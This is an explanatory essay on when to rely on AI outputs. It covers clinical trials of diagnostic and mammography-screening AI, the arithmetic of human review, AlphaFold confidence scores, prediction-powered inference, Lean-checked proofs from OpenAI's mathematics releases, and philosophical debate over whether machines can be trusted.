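In a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues report on the ALLIANCE trial, in which 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three rheumatology cases. Half then consulted Prof. Valmed, a language-model system certified in the European Union for medical use, and the other half their usual sources. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% without it, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Without the second group, readers might have credited the software with an 11-percentage-point improvement that ordinary sources could match.

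MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that physicians who used the software took 94 seconds per case on average, compared with 206 seconds for the others. The time saved would be a real benefit if their confidence had stayed in line with their accuracy. But average confidence in the AI group rose from 39% to 57%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 17 points to 24. The control group was overconfident too, so the software wasn't the only cause. The researchers also found signs of substantial over-reliance on the AI and little under-reliance.

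Prof. Valmed alone was right 33.3% of the time. The trial used three cases, and a tool that always got the same one right would have the same score, so the trial is weak evidence of the software's accuracy on other patients. It does show that certification for medical use doesn't guarantee better diagnoses. Physicians who follow a tool that is no more accurate than their usual sources can expect to work faster, but not to be right more often.

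Some of the same researchers got a different result with medical students. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), students who used a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. This is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The students with the model spent 505 seconds on each case, compared with 287 for the others. The two trials differ in too many ways to show that the extra time caused the improvement, but the students may have done better because they used that time to question the model's answers.

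### Breast screening in Sweden

The best-tested transfer of authority to a medical AI took place in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one in which an AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

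The radiologists saw the AI's score for each mammogram. For scores of 8 and above, they also saw marks on suspicious areas, after reading the image once without them. The AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but only radiologists could decide to recall a woman.

Lång and colleagues deliberately gave up some independence by showing radiologists the score. They expected low scores to make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm and high scores to make them less likely to miss a cancer. The score works like the base rate in the earlier calculation. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, screening found cancer in one in 14 with a score of 10, but in only about one in 5,000 with a score of 1 to 7. A faint shadow should therefore worry a radiologist much more when the score is 10.

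Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. AI-supported screening required 44% fewer readings and did not significantly increase false alarms.

A programme that finds more cancers doesn't necessarily miss fewer dangerous ones, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

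The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers. Their data rule out an increase of more than 18%, so the trial narrowly succeeded, but it didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases" and 12% fewer interval cancers, while an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, describes the same 12% as non-significant.

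Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, with no change in specificity. But sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so it also rises when screening finds a cancer that would never have harmed anyone. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. On those figures, most of the extra cancers wouldn't have surfaced before the next round. Many may have been dangerous cancers that doctors could now treat earlier, and some may have been harmless. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

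The result also comes from a particular context of use. The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and a single centre did all the reading. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and those with two years' experience or less couldn't read mammograms alone. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt AI-supported screening. They would be wise to keep measuring interval cancers. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may rely on the AI too much once they believe it is safe.

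### Removing the last reader

Radiologists in the MASAI trial had to read about 5,000 mammograms that the AI had scored 1 to 7 for each cancer they found among them. Lång and colleagues assume a rate of 50 mammograms an hour, at which this reading would take about 100 hours. A programme short of radiologists therefore has reason to consider leaving these mammograms to the AI.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* estimated the effect of a similar policy from past records. If no radiologist had read the mammograms with a score of 1 to 5, the programme would have avoided 54% of its readings and 39% of its false alarms, but missed 15 (1.6%) of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Those mammograms also included 74 of the 305 interval cancers. The radiologists had missed these too, so skipping the readings would not have lost any detections among them, but it would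 rule out a more careful reader finding such cancers in future. The sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so the share of readings saved would differ in practice.

A prospective Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, compared several combinations of readers on the same mammograms. An AI and one radiologist found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04), but it was alone only for the first reading. Radiologists still met to decide which women to recall, so they could discard the AI's false alarms but couldn't find cancers it hadn't flagged.

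*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* also reports that adding an AI as a third reader, with its results hidden from the two radiologists, did better than conventional double reading. This arrangement keeps both radiologists and the independence of the opinions, but it saves the radiologists no time on the first reading.

### Whether human review makes care worse

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people and AI improved results where people outperformed the AI. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone. At least 20 of the experiments concerned medicine, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The article also describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the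 AI alone.

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla draw a radical conclusion from such findings in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay that *JAMA* published in August 2026. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks:

- gathering information from patients
- listing possible diagnoses
- choosing tests
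- prescribing treatment in line with guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

They expect human review to make care worse once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task. They also predict that autonomous AI will be ready for some of this work by 2030, and that the gap between AI and physicians will widen as AI improves and physicians lose skills they no longer practise.

Two of the authors, Vinod Khosla and his son Neal, stand to gain if they are right. Vinod is a venture capitalist with investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care provider, and Neal is Curai's chief executive. The opening of the essay appears on the website of the investment firm Khosla Ventures. These ties are a good reason to look closely at the evidence, though they don't refute the argument.

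Much of that evidence consists of simulations. In one comparison, an AI system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which hardly any doctor does. The essay's stronger evidence includes a 2023 randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it. The trial tested a narrow task in real patients, with frequent feedback from blood sugar, so it supports AI autonomy in adjusting insulin much better than in medicine generally.

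The American Medical Association (AMA) insists that physicians must stay involved. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). The AMA's framework lists human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology among a physician's lasting duties.

Whyte is right that care involves more than cognitive tasks, but Emanuel and his co-authors limit their claim to those tasks. A doctor could comfort patients and discuss their wishes without overruling an AI's better diagnosis. The AMA's reply therefore gives a reason to keep doctors in medicine, but doesn't show that they should review every AI output.

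A more damaging objection comes from the physician Sumant Ranji, who argues in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that medicine has often improved a measurable process, such as following a guideline, without improving patients' health. Much of the evidence on AI concerns such processes, and much of it comes from simulated patients. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language-model system improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failures.

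That trial supports his general warning, but it tested clinicians who had help from an AI, so it can't show how an AI would perform alone. Ranji's standard also applies to human review. A hospital that has a doctor review an AI's output for safety should be able to show that patients do better because of the review.

The essay concedes that few of its studies took place in real clinical settings. Emanuel, interviewed by Southwick in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), blames this on the lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment. Southwick also cites the cardiologist Eric Topol, who responded that the superiority of AI "remains unproven".

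### Can reviewers tell when the AI is wrong?

The dispute depends largely on whether reviewers can recognise an AI's errors. As with any override, a reviewer's corrections must outnumber the errors she introduces, and this becomes more difficult as the AI improves. Let a be the AI's accuracy, d the share of its errors that she corrects, and f the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrules. Her review raises accuracy when

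(1 − a) × d > a × f.

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules 5% of its right answers. If the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, she corrects 50 errors and introduces 45. If a new version is right in 980 cases, she corrects 10 errors and introduces 49. She is as skilled as before, but her review now adds more errors than it removes. Emanuel gave Southwick the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. Even if the reviewer caught every one of its errors, she would have to overrule fewer than one in 999 of its right answers for her review to reduce the number of errors.

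However, this argument applies only to reviewing every case. Suppose 16 of the new version's 20 errors concern 40 patients who have had lung surgery. If the radiologist reviews only those 40 of the 1,000 patients, she corrects 8 errors and introduces about one. A hospital can arrange this if it knows where the tool fails, which is one more reason to test a tool on unusual patients.

Review can also reduce harm while lowering accuracy. If a missed tumour is again 20 times as bad as a needless scan, a reviewer who finds five tumours that the AI missed and orders 60 needless scans prevents 100 units of harm and causes 60. A hospital might therefore let her order scans for patients the AI has cleared, but require a second opinion before she dismisses a case it has flagged.

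The evidence on whether doctors can recognise an AI's errors is mixed. When the physicians in Everett's trial revised their answers after seeing the AI's, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. These gains over their own first answers don't show that they improved on the AI, and both groups in the trial scored slightly below it on average. The medical students in the rheumatology trial did improve on the AI they used.

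The MASAI breast-screening trial provides some evidence from real patients. Radiologists had instructions to recall any woman whose mammogram the AI rated in roughly the highest 1% of risk, unless it was an obvious false alarm. Among the first 80,000 women, 490 were in this group. The radiologists recalled only 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. If none of the other 301 had cancer, the radiologists spared them needless tests, but the analysis came too early to rule out that some did.

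In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025) found that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged the mammogram than if a radiologist had. The AI's flags may have been more reliable. Or the radiologists at the consensus discussion may have been more sceptical of the AI and accepted only its most convincing flags, in which case they may also have rejected some correct ones.

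These radiologists could look for the suspicious area on the mammogram. Reviewers who see only a probability, or an answer with no source, have much less information, and the experiments on automation bias show how easily a wrong suggestion can mislead them. A hospital should therefore measure d and f for its own staff before it decides whether to keep human review. It would need to record every disagreement between a reviewer and the AI, and follow up flagged patients whether the reviewer acted on the flag or dismissed it.

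### Licences and prescription renewals

If AI is to make some decisions without review, somebody has to authorise it. One proposal is to license autonomous clinical AI much as governments license doctors. A licence could name the tasks the system may perform, require a period of supervised work, and lapse if the system stops meeting the required standard. The FDA's idea of assessing generative AI devices somewhat as physicians are assessed is a step in this direction, although assessing a device isn't the same as licensing it to practise.

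An AI differs from a doctor in ways that affect how it should be licensed. A doctor with a mistaken belief about a drug affects her own patients, while an AI with the same belief could affect patients at every clinic that uses it, perhaps on the same day. An update can also change an AI overnight into what is effectively a different practitioner. A licence should therefore cover one version for one context of use, and the regulator should be able to suspend all copies at once. Suspension would be disruptive if thousands of clinics had come to depend on the system, so they would need doctors who could take over.

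Utah has gone further than most places by trialing automated prescription renewals. Owens says autonomous AI care may spread there before proper regulation exists to support it.

Prescription renewals seem a sensible place to start. A doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it, so the software has less to decide than a doctor prescribing for the first time. The main danger is that something has changed since then. The patient may have become pregnant, started another drug that interacts with this one, or developed kidney disease that makes the old dose too high. Software without this information could renew the prescription with great confidence. A pharmacist might notice the interaction but not know about the kidney disease.

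A state could have physicians check the first renewals of each drug before it lets the software work alone. If they checked 250 renewals and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. That might be acceptable for a skin cream, but not for a blood thinner. The checks would also have to include enough patients whose circumstances had changed. The software could pass any doubtful request to a doctor, which would take a few minutes of her time. The state should therefore set a much stricter standard for granting renewals than for refusing them.

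## Scientific work, where outputs can be tested

A scientist can often test an AI's output before anything depends on it, whereas a patient may take a wrongly renewed drug for weeks before anyone finds the mistake. It can therefore be reasonable for a scientist to use outputs that are probably wrong. Suppose 1% of the compounds in a chemist's library kill a certain bacterium, and 10% of the compounds an AI recommends do. If she tests 100 recommended compounds, she can expect ten to work, compared with one if she picked 100 from the library at random. She loses only the time she spends testing the other 90.

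Her reliance can increase as the tests progress. A recommendation justifies a test in a dish, and success there may justify a test in mice. The decision to give the compound to a patient should rest on those tests and hardly at all on the AI.

### AlphaFold's confidence scores

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold, developed by Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of residues. Each prediction comes with two kinds of confidence score:

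- pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test) rates each residue from 0 to 100. It estimates how well the distances from that residue to its neighbours match those in the real protein. Scores above 90 count as very high confidence, and scores below 70 as low.
- PAE (predicted aligned error) covers pairs of residues. It estimates how far out of place one residue would be if the prediction and the real protein were lined up at the other. The unit is the ångström (Å), a ten-billionth of a metre.

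A pLDDT of 90 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the residue is in the right place, and it gives little information about the residue's position relative to distant parts of the protein. Many proteins consist of compact parts, called domains, joined by flexible links. Every residue in two domains might have a pLDDT of 95 while the PAE between the domains is 25 Å. A biologist could then rely on the shape of each domain, but not on a groove that appears between them.

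Crystallographers use the scores in this way. Their experiments record how a crystal scatters X-rays but lose part of the information needed to work out the structure. They can recover it if they start from a similar structure, and *AlphaFold two years on*, a 2024 review, reports many cases in which a prediction was similar enough. The usual procedure is:

1. Remove the residues with low pLDDT.
2. Split the rest into domains.
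3. Find where each domain fits the X-ray data.
4. Rebuild the parts that don't fit.

According to *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold*, software now does the trimming and splitting. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes a tool that alternates between prediction and rebuilding. A poor prediction may waste some time, but the X-ray data can show that it is wrong.

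### How often high confidence is wrong

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested predictions directly against X-ray data. They used 102 high-quality maps of electron density, which show where a protein's atoms are, and computed them without using the published structures. This let them test the published structures too, because when a prediction and a published structure disagreed, the published structure could have been wrong. The published structures fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.56 for the predictions.

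They also measured how far each residue's central carbon atom was from its published position. For comparison, the last row shows how much the same protein differs between two kinds of crystal.

| pLDDT | Median error | Share off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, different crystal | 0.3 Å | 5% |

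The pLDDT score is informative, since errors become steadily more common as it falls. But even in the top band, above 90, one residue in ten is off by more than 2 Å. Suppose a drug must fit against eight residues in that band. If their errors were independent, all eight would be within 2 Å only 43% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because a whole stretch of the chain often shifts together.

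Whether such errors matter depends on how the prediction is used. Terwilliger and colleagues note that an error of about 1 Å may hardly affect a comparison of distantly related proteins, which often differ by 2 or 3 Å, but could mislead someone fitting a drug into a protein. A biologist could reasonably use the prediction to choose which residue to alter in next week's experiment, but she should get an experimental structure before spending a year designing a drug around it.

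Details are less reliable than the overall path of the chain. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of the side chains (the atoms that branch off the chain) differed in shape from the published structure, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the X-ray data. The share that was clearly incompatible was also 7% among the residues of most interest to biologists, those the original papers had discussed by name.

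An expert can't easily spot these errors by eye. Only 0.2% of the predicted side chains had an unusual shape, compared with 1.5% in the published structures. So the wrong parts of a prediction tend to look at least as plausible as the right ones, much like a language model's fluent mistakes.

The sample was favourable to AlphaFold in one respect, because 86% of its residues had a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins. The figures for the lower bands are also based on few residues. The error rates are for AlphaFold 2, which ignored drugs and other molecules attached to a protein. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can include many of these, so it needs its own error rates. Read, Baker and colleagues (2023) argued in *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology* that experiments would still be necessary.

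### Correcting thousands of AI labels with a few hundred checks

A researcher can test a single AI prediction against a crystal structure. With thousands of outputs, the researcher can test a random sample and use the results to correct a total calculated from all of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a method for this in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023).

Suppose a biologist has 10,000 microscope images and wants to know what share of them show an infected cell. An AI labels 30% of them positive. She labels 200 randomly chosen images by hand and finds that 28% are positive, while the AI labelled 33% of the same 200 positive. The AI's rate is 5 points too high on the sample, so she subtracts 5 points from its overall figure:

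30% − (33% − 28%) = 25%.

In general, let f be the AI's label for an image and Y the true label, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. With N unlabelled images and n labelled ones, the estimate is

(average of f over the N images) − (average of f − Y over the n images).

*Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls the correction a "rectifier". It removes the AI's bias on average, even if nobody understands the cause of the bias. The 95% confidence interval extends on each side of the estimate by about

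1.96 × √(variance of f / N + variance of (f − Y) / n).

The first term is tiny when N is large. The second depends on how often the AI disagrees with the hand labels, so the interval widens when the AI is inaccurate.

Suppose two AIs label the same 200 cell images, 56 of which show an infected cell. The good AI wrongly labels 14 images positive and misses 4 infected cells. The poor one wrongly labels 40 positive and misses 30. Both label 66 images positive, so the estimated infection rate needs the same correction of 5 percentage points, from 33% to 28%.

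| Method | Good AI | Poor AI |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all the AI's labels as true | 30% (29.1 to 30.9) | 30% (29.1 to 30.9) |
| Use only the 200 hand labels | 28% (21.8 to 34.2) | 28% (21.8 to 34.2) |
| Prediction-powered inference | 25% (20.8 to 29.2) | 25% (16.8 to 33.2) |
| Prediction-powered inference with a weight | 25.8% (21.9 to 29.6) | 27.5% (21.4 to 33.6) |

If the biologist accepts every label, she gets the narrowest interval, but it ignores the AI's errors and probably doesn't contain the true figure. With the good AI, the corrected interval is about as narrow as one from 400 hand labels. With the poor AI, the corrected interval is wider than one from the hand labels alone, so she would have done better to ignore the AI.

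The last row uses PPI++, a refinement by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, which *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) lists as published in a statistics journal this year. It starts from the hand-labelled figure and adds only part of the AI's adjustment:

28% + λ × (30% − 33%).

The weight λ is chosen to make the interval as narrow as possible. It is 0.74 for the good AI and 0.17 for the poor one, so how much the biologist relies on the AI depends on what the sample shows about it. A single weight for all cases may still be too crude. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, using the predictions for only some kinds of case works better than using them all.

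The method assumes that the 200 images are a random sample of the same population and that the hand labels are right. If the biologist labels only the clearest images, the correction will be too small wherever the AI does worse on blurry ones. The method also corrects only the total. She can publish the 25% with a sound confidence interval without knowing which of the AI's positive images are false, so a doctor couldn't use those labels to treat individual patients.

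### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check every step of an argument. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI can write a statement and its proof in full formal detail. A small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If a proof passes, a reader needs very little trust in its author, because Lean applies the same rules to AI and human authors. The reader still relies on the checking program, but it is the same for every proof and many people have examined it.

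On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release comprised 722 manuscripts on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*).

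The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

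These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate, because experts had hardly begun to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version.

A mathematician can still use an unchecked result as a hint, or state it as an assumption, as many papers do with the unproven Riemann hypothesis. She should be careful about combining several. If an argument needs five unchecked results, each 95% likely to be right and with independent errors, the chance that all five are right is only about 77%.

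### What the checker leaves to the reader

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement is the one the author intended. The twin prime conjecture, for example, holds that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Someone might formalise it as follows:

For every number N, there are primes p and q greater than N whose difference is at most 2.

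This statement allows p and q to be the same prime, with a difference of 0, which is easy to miss. It then follows from there being infinitely many primes, which the ancient Greeks knew. Lean would accept the proof, and an unwary reader might announce that an AI had solved a famous problem.

Requiring p and q to differ may not be enough. In Lean's natural numbers, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0, so 5 − 101 counts as "at most 2", and a reader has to know Lean as well as the mathematics to notice this.

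Reading the statements is still much less work than reading the proofs. By August 2026 OpenAI had published ten results, all with Lean proofs, in a 249-page document. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader can check the translation into Lean by examining only twelve formal statements. The model formalised its own arguments, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, so if it misunderstood a problem, it could make the same mistake in both the argument and its Lean version. A mathematician who knows the problem should therefore check the statements independently.

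A valid proof may also be less original than its author claims. OpenAI said that nobody had made progress on the main result of the August problems for at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Lean also doesn't verify how somebody found a proof. OpenAI said that a single agent had produced nearly every October paper from a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model. A mathematician can therefore be fully confident in a theorem while doubting what it shows about the AI.

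### When testing can't keep up

The October results each took ChatGPT Pro an average of about three hours of computing. With 42% formalised, roughly 216 of the 372 main results still needed another kind of check. If each check took two weeks, one expert would need more than eight years to finish them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field and found only seven relevant and one verified in Lean. In the same article, Alex Townsend of Cornell University argues that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have let mathematicians start with the results that needed the least checking.

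Formalisation may shorten this queue. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Laboratory science has no equivalent, since a new drug may need years of trials. Nor can anyone test a prediction about the climate in 2060 sooner by buying more computers. Like a doctor with a ten-year cancer forecast, a scientist with such a prediction can test the AI only on past data or on shorter forecasts.

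A chemist who tests only the compounds the AI recommends can't see what it misses, and a hospital that follows up only flagged patients has the same problem. If her library contains 10,000 compounds, about 100 of them kill the bacterium, and testing the AI's 100 recommendations finds only ten of those. If she tested 90 of the recommendations and ten randomly chosen compounds, she would expect about nine successes instead of ten, but over many rounds she would get a rough idea of what the AI misses.

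Published successes can mislead in a similar way. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, or about one in eleven. Someone who brings the model their own problem should expect a success rate closer to that than to what a repository full of solutions suggests. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help mathematicians learn where it is weak.

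### Whether science could produce more and understand less

Even if scientists tested every output, they might come to rely on AI in ways that harm science as a whole. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn of three illusions:

- Scientists may think they understand something because an AI predicts it well. A biologist with an accurate protein structure may still not know why the protein folds that way.
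- They may think they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI. A laboratory that studied only proteins with high pLDDT scores would neglect many flexible ones.
- They may think an AI has no point of view, although its training data and design reflect particular people's choices.

Some evidence supports the concern about narrow questions. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyzed tens of millions of papers and found that scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but that AI-assisted research covered a narrower range of topics. The study was observational, and part of the pattern may arise because AI is easiest to use where data are plentiful.

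The October release raises the question of who chooses the problems. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether the question was worth asking. Melissa Lee, of Monash University, wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. If the proof is valid, he can rely on the theorem, but he has learned little about why it is true.

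One answer to Messeri and Crockett is the philosopher Eamon Duede's earlier argument, from 2023, that a scientist needn't understand an AI to learn from it. She can treat its output as a suggestion about where to look, then justify her conclusion by ordinary means. Something like this may already be happening in mathematics. OpenAI reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that an AI-generated disproof it shared in May 2026 had already inspired further work. That is OpenAI's own account, but mathematicians have often learned from difficult proofs by simplifying them, whoever wrote them.

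Duede's argument seems right about a single result, but it doesn't remove the concern about the whole field, because researchers can reach many well-justified conclusions and still never ask an important question. Funding some research on questions that AI handles badly would help with that in a way that lower error rates would not.

### What researchers do and what they trust

Many scientists use AI without considering it trustworthy. Elsevier surveyed more than 3,200 researchers in 113 countries in August and September 2025 for its report *Researcher of the Future*. It found that 58% used AI tools in their work, up from 37% in 2024, but only 22% considered AI tools trustworthy. At least 36% therefore used AI tools that they did not consider trustworthy. The survey is a year old, and both figures may have changed.

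That can be reasonable if they check what the tools produce, but the survey doesn't show how often they do. The term "AI tools" also covers everything from AlphaFold to chatbots. Elsevier sells AI products built on scientific literature, so it has an interest in findings such as that 55% said training on peer-reviewed content would increase their confidence.

Finding and summarising recent research was the most common use of AI, at 61%, and 51% used it for literature reviews. Among corporate researchers in the survey, 47% would not use AI to generate hypotheses, according to IT Brief UK. They may have good reasons, such as confidentiality or enjoying that part of the job, but using AI for summaries and not hypotheses is nearly backwards as a way of limiting errors. A bad hypothesis will probably fail when somebody tests it, but a summary that misreports a paper may end up in the next article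 unless the researcher checks the paper.

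## Whether calibrated confidence is really trust, and who is responsible

Scientists who use AI without considering it trustworthy are relying on it without trusting it. Some philosophers think that people can only rely on machines, not trust them. If they are right, calibrated confidence is a good standard for reliance, but calling it trust is a mistake.

### The case against trusting a machine

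The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill. When something we merely rely on fails, we are disappointed, but when someone we trust lets us down, we may feel betrayed.

*Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) applies this distinction to medicine and illustrates it with two examples. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday plans his burglary around it. He relies on her to go out, but it would be odd to say he trusts her. A man with a chronic illness visits the doctor who has treated him for 15 years, confident that she will ease his pain. He both relies on her and trusts her.

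The burglar's confidence may be perfectly calibrated, and better calibrated than the patient's, so calibration can't be what turns reliance into trust. Hatherley discusses several accounts of what does. For Baier, it is goodwill. For Russell Hardin, it is the belief that the other person takes my interests into account because they are mine. On other accounts, I trust you to do something when I think you ought to do it, and don't merely predict that you will.

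An AI meets none of these conditions. It has no motives, and blaming it for missing a fatal disease would make no sense. Hatherley compares trusting an AI to trusting the sun to rise.

He thinks the dispute is about more than terminology, because if AI becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors will have a duty to defer to it, and patients will come to depend on something that can't care about them. Another critic, Ryan, argues that talk of trusting AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and deploy it.

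If trust requires goodwill or the possibility of blame, Hatherley's conclusion follows. It doesn't change the rules for reliance, because a radiologist deciding whether to order a scan needs the same probability and the same threshold whether or not she calls her attitude trust. Hatherley suggests speaking of "reliable AI", and the NHS report had already replaced "trust" with "confidence". But the objection does show that calibrated confidence, which covers what a user should believe and do, leaves out what anybody owes her if the system fails.

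### What the replies would change in practice

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) address a related worry, that a doctor can't justifiably believe an output if she can't see how the system reached it. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls the demand for such insight the Explanation View. Durán and Jongsma reply that a reliable process can justify her belief even if she has no insight into it. They call this position computational reliabilism. According to *Misplaced Trust and Distrust* (2022), it rests on four criteria:

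- methods for verifying and validating the system
- robustness analysis, which tests whether results hold up when conditions change
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

Doctors have long used treatments that they could not fully explain. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a 2025 review, gives the example of aspirin, which was used successfully before anyone understood its mechanism. A hospital that applied the same standard to AI would spend less on explaining individual outputs and more on testing the system with its own patients.

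Hatherley could agree with all of this, since a reliable process still has no goodwill. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) summarises the work of the philosopher Alvarado, who concedes more to Hatherley. Alvarado thinks AI could merit at most "epistemic trust", meaning trust in it purely as a source of information, and he leaves open whether it merits even that.

In *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, Nickel (2022) answers the objection more directly. He argues that a doctor trusts a tool when she gives it discretionary authority, which means letting it answer a question she used to answer with her own judgement. For example, she may once have combined a few test results with her own observations to decide whether a frail patient should have a procedure, but now relies largely on a colour-coded risk score. She predicts that the score will be accurate, and also thinks it ought to be, because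 that is what it is for.

The makers of AI software can have obligations to a doctor who relies on it, though the software itself can't. If they advertised it as reliable for her purpose and it isn't, she may justly blame them. Nickel contrasts this with the "simple trust" of Ferrario and colleagues, in which a doctor trusts a tool once experience has satisfied her that she needn't keep checking it. If that trust turns out to be unwise, she can blame only herself.

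In practice, Nickel's account would treat a tool's context of use as a promise from its makers, much as the contractual account of trust does. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025) reports that experts agreed on a similar definition, in which trust means giving an AI discretionary power over a specific task. Nickel leaves open whether this kind of trust is ultimately trust in the makers. If it is, Hatherley has less to object to, because the makers are people.

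A third group locates trust in people and institutions from the start. According to *Between map and maze*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that we should make institutions trustworthy instead of encouraging people to trust more. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021) accept Baier's distinction and conclude that reliance is the better starting point. Someone who trusts a technology company accepts that it may betray them, whereas someone who relies on it under enforceable rules has a remedy.

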